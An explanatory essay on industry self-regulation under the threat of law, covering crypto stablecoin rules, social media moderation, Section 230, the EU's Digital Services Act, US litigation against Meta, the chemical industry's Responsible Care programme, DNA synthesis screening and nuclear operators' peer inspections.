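The United States adopted its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025. The act covers stablecoins meant for payments. Most issuers need a regulator's approval and must hold at least a dollar of permitted reserves for each dollar of stablecoins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the act does not cover algorithmic stablecoins such as TerraUSD. A federal bank regulator has written detailed rules on reserves, redemption and supervision, which take effect on 18 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

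The United States still has no comprehensive federal law for exchanges like FTX. The Clarity Act would have split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, giving most of it to the much smaller CFTC. The industry campaigned for the bill, and NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported that before the vote an executive of the exchange Coinbase called the lack of clear oversight "an abomination". Opponents thought the industry wanted rules that were too lenient. On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50; it needed 60 to pass. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes that senators never voted separately on the bill's rules against market manipulation.

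On 5 October the CFTC proposed a substitute that uses its existing power over crypto trading with borrowed money. Exchanges that offer such trading to the public could opt into federal rules instead of relying mainly on state licences (Lang and Shakil, 2026, *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules*). Those that did would have to guard against manipulation and provide "proof of reserves", evidence that they hold the assets they owe to customers. Such evidence could have exposed FTX, but only if it covered the exchange's debts as well as its assets.

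The proposal could also cover some purchases that customers pay for in full, if the exchange offers them credit they do not use. It would not cover other ordinary purchases, as Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) explains. An exchange might therefore be able to avoid the rules by not offering credit. The SEC's programme for investment banks had a similar weakness, although those banks could leave without giving up any business.

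## Company rules under threat of law: social media

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act relies on voluntary regulation. It lets online companies decide for themselves what to do about most harmful posts. Christopher Cox, who said as SEC chairman in 2008 that voluntary regulation does not work, was a Republican congressman when he and the Democrat Ron Wyden added the provision to the telecommunications bill in August 1995. The bill became law the following February and provoked Barlow's *Declaration*. Section 230 survived when the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in the same act, and social media developed under it.

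### The bet in Section 230

Before 1996, a company could get into more legal trouble by moderating than by doing nothing. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated another service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's accusations against a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts and advertised that it did so.

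Under Section 230, courts may not treat a service as the publisher of what its users post, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. Cox and Wyden expected companies would then moderate because their customers wanted them to. Section 230 does not require moderation, although federal criminal law and copyright law still apply.

Courts read the protection broadly. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user posted ads for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL to remove the posts. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that AOL was immune from liability even after he had warned it, reasoning that companies would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about. The ruling protected lawful speech, but it left Zeran with nobody to sue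 except the anonymous user.

In 2018 Congress narrowed platforms' protection from lawsuits over what users post, to allow more suits over sex trafficking. Minow and Minow's *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* reports that this may have made trafficking harder for police to track.

### How moderation works

Large platforms follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company writes rules, which usually ban much that the law allows, such as nudity and most insults based on race.
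2. Software compares new posts with material the company has already banned, and estimates how likely other posts are to break a rule.
3. Human reviewers, many of whom work for contractors, look at doubtful cases and at posts that users report.
4. The company deletes the post, labels it or shows it to fewer people, and may suspend the account. The user can usually appeal.

Software alone makes too many mistakes because most posts are harmless. Suppose users write a billion posts a day, of which a million break a rule. A program that catches 95 percent of the bad posts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others will find 950,000 violations but also flag about 5 million innocent posts. A company can require more certainty before it deletes a post, but then it misses more violations.

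Companies' published figures can make moderation look easier than it is. Facebook's software found 24 percent of the hate speech the company removed in late 2017 before any user reported it, and 97 percent in late 2020. But in internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Facebook employees estimated that the company acted on only 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the site. Both figures can be right because the 97 percent covers only hate speech that Facebook removed.

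### Which harms a platform wants to reduce

Platforms remove spam and gore largely because users would otherwise leave, which is also why email providers filter spam. Advertisers can also press platforms to act. In 2017 several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech, but its revenue from July to September was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers who could not afford to leave.

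The incentive to limit a harm is weaker, or reversed, when the harm keeps people on the site. In an experiment with Twitter users, researchers compared the posts that the company's ranking algorithm chose with the newest posts from the same accounts. The algorithm showed more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents, although users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

Harmful advertising brings in money directly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the same documents, Meta normally banned suspected advertisers only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission,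 the EU's executive, published a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough against scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described the risk as largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports.

### Europe's hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary.

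Outside organizations, rather than the companies, did the counting. In each round, between 12 and 39 of them, mostly anti-racism charities, reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what happened. The Commission compiled the results.

| Monitoring round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
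| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% |

This is better evidence than most voluntary schemes produce, and the improvement in the first year was large. But the rounds tested how companies handled a few thousand reports, often from organizations they knew, and did not measure how much hate speech users saw. A 100 percent removal rate would also have been the wrong goal, because the organizations could be wrong about the law.

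The companies improved fastest in 2017, while Germany was passing a law with fines of up to €50 million and the Commission was warning that it might propose legislation too. Their performance then fell in 2021 and 2022. By then the EU was writing a binding law, so good results could no longer prevent one. The pandemic had also disrupted reviewers' work. Results differed widely between companies, and in the last round YouTube removed 90 percent of the reported posts while Twitter removed 45 percent.

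### The disinformation codes

Disinformation was harder to measure because most of it is legal and nobody had agreed on what to count. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed an EU code in 2018, promising to close fake accounts, label political advertisements and cut off advertising income to sites that spread falsehoods. The companies reported on their own progress. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending and policy, concluded that the code had failed to hold the companies accountable. Their reports lacked detail, and the European Commission could not verify them without the underlying data.

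A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and common measures for reporting, but Twitter withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it. In January 2025 several of the remaining companies dropped individual commitments, and Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's rankings.

On 1 July 2025 the code became part of the system set up by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary, but outside auditors must check every year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. When the Commission judges whether a platform has dealt with its risks, it can also consider an unexplained refusal to join. This gives the commitments some force, although a company can still reduce its exposure by committing to less.

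### Shared databases of known images

Companies have cooperated best against material that almost all of them want to remove. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a short code, or hash, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. A platform can compare each upload with the hashes of known images of child abuse without keeping the images. When one company finds a new image and adds its hash to a shared list, the others can detect it too, and using the list costs little.

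Possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime, and American companies must report any they become aware of to a national clearing house, though they do not have to search for them. The clearing house received about 36 million reports in 2023, more than 30 million of them from Meta's services. Apple, which had dropped a plan to scan photographs in its online storage after privacy objections, sent 267. Part of the gap arises because Meta's services give people far more opportunity to share images publicly, but the number of reports also depends heavily on whether a company chooses to search.

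Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos in December 2016, after pressure from European governments. It was severely tested in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of those during upload. The other 300,000 appeared on the site before they were removed, some because users had edited the video enough to change its hash.

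Unlike most other voluntary measures, the databases have lasted through changes of ownership and politics. But companies cannot use them to detect new material, and outsiders cannot inspect the terrorism list for lawful news footage or political speech that companies added by mistake. Since June 2022, EU law has also required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

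### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta tried to make its decisions more accountable by creating the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in late 2020. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it cannot revoke. The board can overrule the company on an individual post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can recommend changes to the rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them. The board cannot order changes to the algorithms that rank posts or to the advertising business.

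In 2023 users submitted almost 400,000 appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta in about nine out of ten of those decisions, but this doesn't show how often Meta was wrong overall, because the board chose which appeals to hear.

Minow and Minow cite a 2020 survey in which 47 percent of Americans favoured independent boards to review such decisions, 18 percent the companies and 5 percent the federal government. But public support does not give a board much power. They also describe the legal scholar Thomas Kadri's objection that Meta's imitation of a court entrenches its own power. Later events support him. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025, and three months later the Oversight Board complained that the company had acted hastily and published no assessment of the effect on human rights.

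### Community Notes

In 2021, Twitter, now X, began letting volunteer users write short notes that correct or add context to a post. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The software treats a rating of "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and explains each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

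The system works out raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. A note generally appears once its score reaches 0.40. In this simplified example, the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Note | First camp approving | Second camp approving | Slant | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
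| A | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

If the first camp supplied 90 of 100 raters, Note A would win an ordinary vote with 90 percent. Under X's scoring it gets zero, because viewpoint explains all of its support. This makes it hard for a majority to use notes against a minority. Ostrom would have recognized the arrangement, in which users monitor one another under rules suited to the place, but X's owner controls the software and can change it.

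The requirement for agreement also keeps most notes from readers. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent of them had never appeared publicly. Many of the unpublished notes were probably poor or unnecessary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to all users in 74 percent of cases. When the camps disagree about the facts, a correct note may never win enough support from both.

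Notes that appear do reduce sharing. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford compared about 40,000 posts with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was visible, reposts fell by 46 percent. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 percent, which suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts came before the note appeared. The institute's study found that the average wait for a note had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 in 2025, but most posts spread within hours.

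### The retreat after 2022

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed about half its staff. Within two months the company had stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about Covid-19 and disbanded its council of outside safety advisers. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its safety engineers from 279 to 55. A study of English-language posts found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher in the months after the purchase than before it.

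Advertisers cut their spending, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The loss was much larger than Facebook's in 2020, but the company did not restore its old rules. In August 2024 X sued a group through which advertisers had coordinated their standards, and the group closed within days.

From 2016, Meta paid independent organizations to check doubtful posts. It put warnings on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that Meta would end this programme in the United States and adopt a version of Community Notes. He said it would also allow more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limit its automated searches to severe violations.

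Zuckerberg argued that the old system made too many mistakes, and he had some evidence. Meta reported that wrongful removals in the United States fell by about half in the following months. Bullying and violent images on Facebook became slightly more common by the company's own estimate, but still accounted for fewer than one view in a thousand. Meta publishes no comparable figure for false claims, so these numbers do not measure the effect of ending fact-checking. By September 2025 American users had written about 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6 percent.

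The political pressure on Meta had also changed direction. Donald Trump, who took office two weeks after the announcement, had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the previous year. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "Probably." The threat of law can therefore make a company drop safety rules as well as adopt them. One owner or chief executive could undo years of voluntary work in a few weeks, but for the time being Meta kept its fact-checking programme in the EU, where it operated under a law with large fines.

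### When a threat works

In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie found that the more successful cases of self-regulation they examined all involved a credible threat of government regulation. Their cases covered films, video games, broadcast advertising, airline reservation systems and digital platforms. They concluded that self-regulation combined with such a threat may work better than government action alone, because technology changes quickly and companies know more about their own operations. They called their sample small and exploratory, and the cases were not randomly selected.

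Video games show how company rules can work under threat of law. After Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, the industry created a rating board, and large shops agreed not to sell games rated for adults to children. The FTC sent children into shops to test this. In 2000, 85 percent of them bought such a game, but in 2013 only 13 percent did. The threat had weakened by then, because the Supreme Court had struck down a California law on violent games in 2011. Shops kept checking customers' ages because it cost them little.

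American Airlines and United owned the two main airline reservation systems and listed their own flights first, which earned them bookings. They did not stop until a federal agency banned the practice in 1984. A social media company that earns more when teenagers stay longer has a similar incentive. Voluntary limits reduce its revenue every day, so the threat of law must remain credible for as long as the limits are supposed to last.

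Cusumano and colleagues argued that companies also have a reason to act because users' trust is a resource the whole industry depends on. But they observed that platforms' revenues kept rising while their reputations suffered. Each company bears only part of the harm from lost trust, as Olson's theory would predict.

### The case against regulating speech

A law against harmful posts has to define them, and a different government may later enforce that definition. Minow and Minow warn of "severe risks of suppressing speech" and of harm to competition, because large companies can afford to comply more easily than new ones. In the United States, much hateful or false speech is lawful, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally protected speech too. A platform's own rules can therefore restrict posts that Congress could not ban.

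Private control has risks too, since a few companies decide what billions of people may say and most users cannot take their audience elsewhere. But a user banned from one platform can still speak on another, while a legal ban applies throughout the country.

Germany tested the argument with its Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, which took full effect in January 2018. When someone complained, large platforms had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within a week. A company that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million. The act set no penalty for deleting lawful posts, so critics expected companies to delete too much.

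In the first six months YouTube removed 27 percent of the posts that people reported under NetzDG, Facebook 21 percent and Twitter 11 percent, so platforms evidently did not delete everything that was reported. But they usually checked posts against their own rules first, and some removals never entered these figures. The Future of Free Speech, a research centre that opposes such laws, later examined comments that had disappeared from popular German Facebook pages and YouTube channels, and judged about 99 percent of them legal. That is strong evidence that platforms and page owners remove much more than the law demands, but not that NetzDG was the cause, because the share was also high in France and Sweden.

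Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) seems to have reduced hate speech. The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared German Twitter users with users in Austria, which had no such law at the time. Hateful posts about migration became less common and less intense in Germany relative to Austria, while posts on other subjects did not change. Germany replaced most of NetzDG with the EU's Digital Services Act in 2024.

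### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act relies less on deadlines for individual posts. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for annual audits and give researchers access to data. They must also explain removals to users, who can take a dispute to an independent body. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

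X received the first fine, €120 million in December 2025, for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Shopping sites later received larger fines. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reported that AliExpress was fined €550 million in July 2026, the largest penalty up to then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Temu was fined €200 million, and the Commission later accepted its compliance plan, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

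Cases about the design of social media have moved more slowly. In July 2026 the European Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Later that month it accused TikTok of failing to protect minors, as MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported. Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any fine. The case on Meta's scam advertisements took more than two and a half years to reach that stage.

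Enforcement has nevertheless changed some behaviour. The Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is still fighting the fine in court and that the US government has said it will join the challenge. The strength of the DSA's threat therefore depends partly on whether the EU is willing to enforce it despite US opposition.

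### Age limits

Most platforms have long set a minimum age of 13 because a 1998 American law requires websites to get parental consent before collecting data from younger children. The platforms mostly took users' word for their age.

Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children were kept off the platforms, because some had several accounts and others could open new ones with a false age.

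An experiment with American students supports an economic argument for a common limit. The average participant wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the university, including themselves, give it up. Many stayed partly because they did not want to be left out, so individual choice kept them on a service they would have preferred nobody used. An age limit can solve this problem only if it keeps most of the group off.

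Age checks also burden adults, because a platform may ask them for a document or a face scan to tell them apart from children. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. A contractor had collected the photos to settle disputes over age.

The size of the harm remains uncertain. As Facebook spread across American universities between 2004 and 2006, students' mental health worsened after it arrived, compared with that of students at universities that didn't have it yet. But in 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research and did not find enough evidence to say that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

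### The American trials

American states and families got around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. Both companies have appealed, so a higher court may still decide that Section 230 bars such claims.

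Meta faced larger penalties from the states. In August a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). An earlier penalty brought the total to $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) noted that investors seemed unconcerned, since Meta had made a profit of about $60 billion the year before.

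On 26 August, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. Under the main restrictions, Americans under 18 may use the apps for at most two hours a day and not at all between midnight and 6 a.m. (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). Meta must also get better at detecting users' ages. Most of the rules last ten years.

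Meta's settlement guarantees the states $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta must also tighten its own time limits. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. It also makes Meta less likely to lose teenagers to apps without limits, a risk no company had been willing to accept voluntarily.

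Spread over a decade, even the full amount would cost Meta less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue each year. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) put that revenue at $201 billion. The product changes may matter more, but the public may struggle to judge them. According to Bansal and Hendrix, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm and that a time limit does not change what the algorithm recommends.

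Later cases have also ended without a verdict. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers before a second Los Angeles trial could reach opening statements in November. According to Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), the terms are secret, so neither the public nor other companies can learn from them which designs are unacceptable.

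In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had misled its users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge set it at $25 billion on 21 October. If the judgment survives, a company's statements about its own voluntary rules will carry a serious legal risk, which could lead companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

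## Industry clubs with and without penalties

A company that writes its own safety rules can also drop them, as Meta and X did. In an industry association, competitors adopt the same rules, and the association may inspect members or expel those that don't follow them. Some associations can do little more than ask members to comply, while others can close a business. When some companies in an industry don't join, researchers can compare members with non-members, which was rarely possible in the internet cases.

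### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, introduced a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

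Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. Companies had to adopt the practices but did not have to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members but never had, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was that antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other.

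In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

US law requires manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical a plant releases, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on members' reports to the association. For each of 246 chemicals, they divided the pounds released by the size of the accidental spill that triggers an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for mild ones, such as isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic would score 10, while one that released 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 4. King and Lenox then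 estimated the normal score for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below it.

Members polluted more than non-members in 1990, even after accounting for size and type of business. They were also larger and better known, which fits Olson's theory, since a well-known company has the most to lose from its industry's bad reputation.

The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period. After adjusting for size and other differences, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

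The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox looked only at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. In later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't, members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable nonmember plants.

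King and Lenox suggest that some poor performers joined to protect themselves. After an accident, a member can cite the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Membership also makes careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders, and if nobody checks, a careless firm gets this benefit while spending little. King and Lenox could not observe firms' motives, and dirty firms might also have joined because they had the most to learn. If so, they should have improved faster than the rest.

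### Accidents, audits and reputation

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain. One possible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, whereas routine emissions mostly affect its neighbours.

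The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. An association can reduce this harm by changing what people think of its members, whether or not they pollute less.

The association put more pressure on its members in the late 1990s. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for adopting all the practices and began reporting slow members to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on some measures and show them the results. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. The association's vice president told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added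 a compulsory security programme with outside checks (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

From 2005, members also needed certification by an outside auditor, much as critics had recommended. Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found that certification had no discernible effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136 plants.

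The auditors' criteria may explain this. Nash notes that the association's earlier, optional reviews checked, for example, whether a company had a documented plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The results after 2005 suggest that checks achieve little if a company can pass them without reducing its emissions.

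The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than the chemical industry's overall. That comparison does not show what the programme contributed, because members differ from other firms in size and many other ways.

Chemical distributors buy from manufacturers and deliver to customers, and their association does expel members. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have their policies checked, and later nine more for refusing inspections. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept this, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors they used, and a distributor that failed could lose its supplier. Nash calls this arrangement, which makes large manufacturers gatekeepers, "lead industry regulation".

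### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA over the internet. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Checking orders costs the seller money and may delay delivery, while the benefit goes to the public. A buyer who wants to avoid the checks needs only one seller that does not check, just as an attacker needs only a few networks that allow forged addresses.

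In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders as follows:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, an expert reviews the order, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.
3. The company checks the customer's identity and, for a dangerous sequence, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.
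4. The company refuses orders it cannot clear, and keeps records in case investigators need them.

Conditions favoured cooperation at the time. Four companies controlled 80 percent of the market, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed their suppliers to screen, according to Loke. The US health department published guidance that was weaker than either of the two standards the industry had already written. But companies outside the consortium could ignore all three documents.

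Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT tested the screening by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 companies. They disguised the orders in simple ways and told the FBI about the experiment in advance. Thirty-six of the companies, or 95 percent, shipped the DNA, including consortium members. The test does not show how often criminals try to buy such material, and some companies may have shipped because they trusted the customer. But it shows that a buyer could get past most of these companies' checks with modest effort, whether or not the company belonged to the consortium.

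The industry has responded well to some weaknesses. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. They had privately told the software's suppliers about the problem, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. No government ordered the updates, which protect the public only where companies install them and act on the warnings.

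Governments have pressed companies to screen mainly through research funding. A White House framework published in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

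### From a voluntary pause to a funding condition

Half a century earlier, research funding had given force to voluntary rules in biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria altered this way might spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

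About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Most agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Several well-known scientists voted against the recommendations, including James Watson, who had signed Berg's appeal.

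According to Loke, a large part of the motive was to avoid outside regulation. The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees has argued that commercial competition would now make such a consensus far harder to reach.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants, so scientists who broke them could lose their funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH grants after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. The conditions did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many of these companies said they would follow them.

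No known epidemic resulted from recombinant DNA research, but that is weak evidence that the pause or the rules prevented one. The NIH began relaxing its requirements within a few years because the experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared. Asilomar shows that a small profession can stop profitable or prestigious work for several months while it writes rules, but not how long the pause would have lasted without a public funder ready to take over.

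### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar fault had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier, but no warning had reached the operators. That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons from such incidents and inspect one another's plants. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined.

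Nuclear plant operators had unusually strong reasons to care about their competitors' safety. Another serious accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. US federal law also makes every operator contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other*.

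INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends around two weeks watching operators work, checking equipment and interviewing employees. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, its president shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. This puts pressure on a chief executive who might dismiss a written report, because his colleagues know that his plant could endanger theirs.

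Poor grades can cost operators money as well as embarrass them. The operators jointly own an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires operators to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident. Insurance can create moral hazard, much as the expectation of bailouts did in banking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists ways for insurers to offset this, including charging riskier customers more and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. INPO's inspections give the operators' insurer the information it needs to do both.

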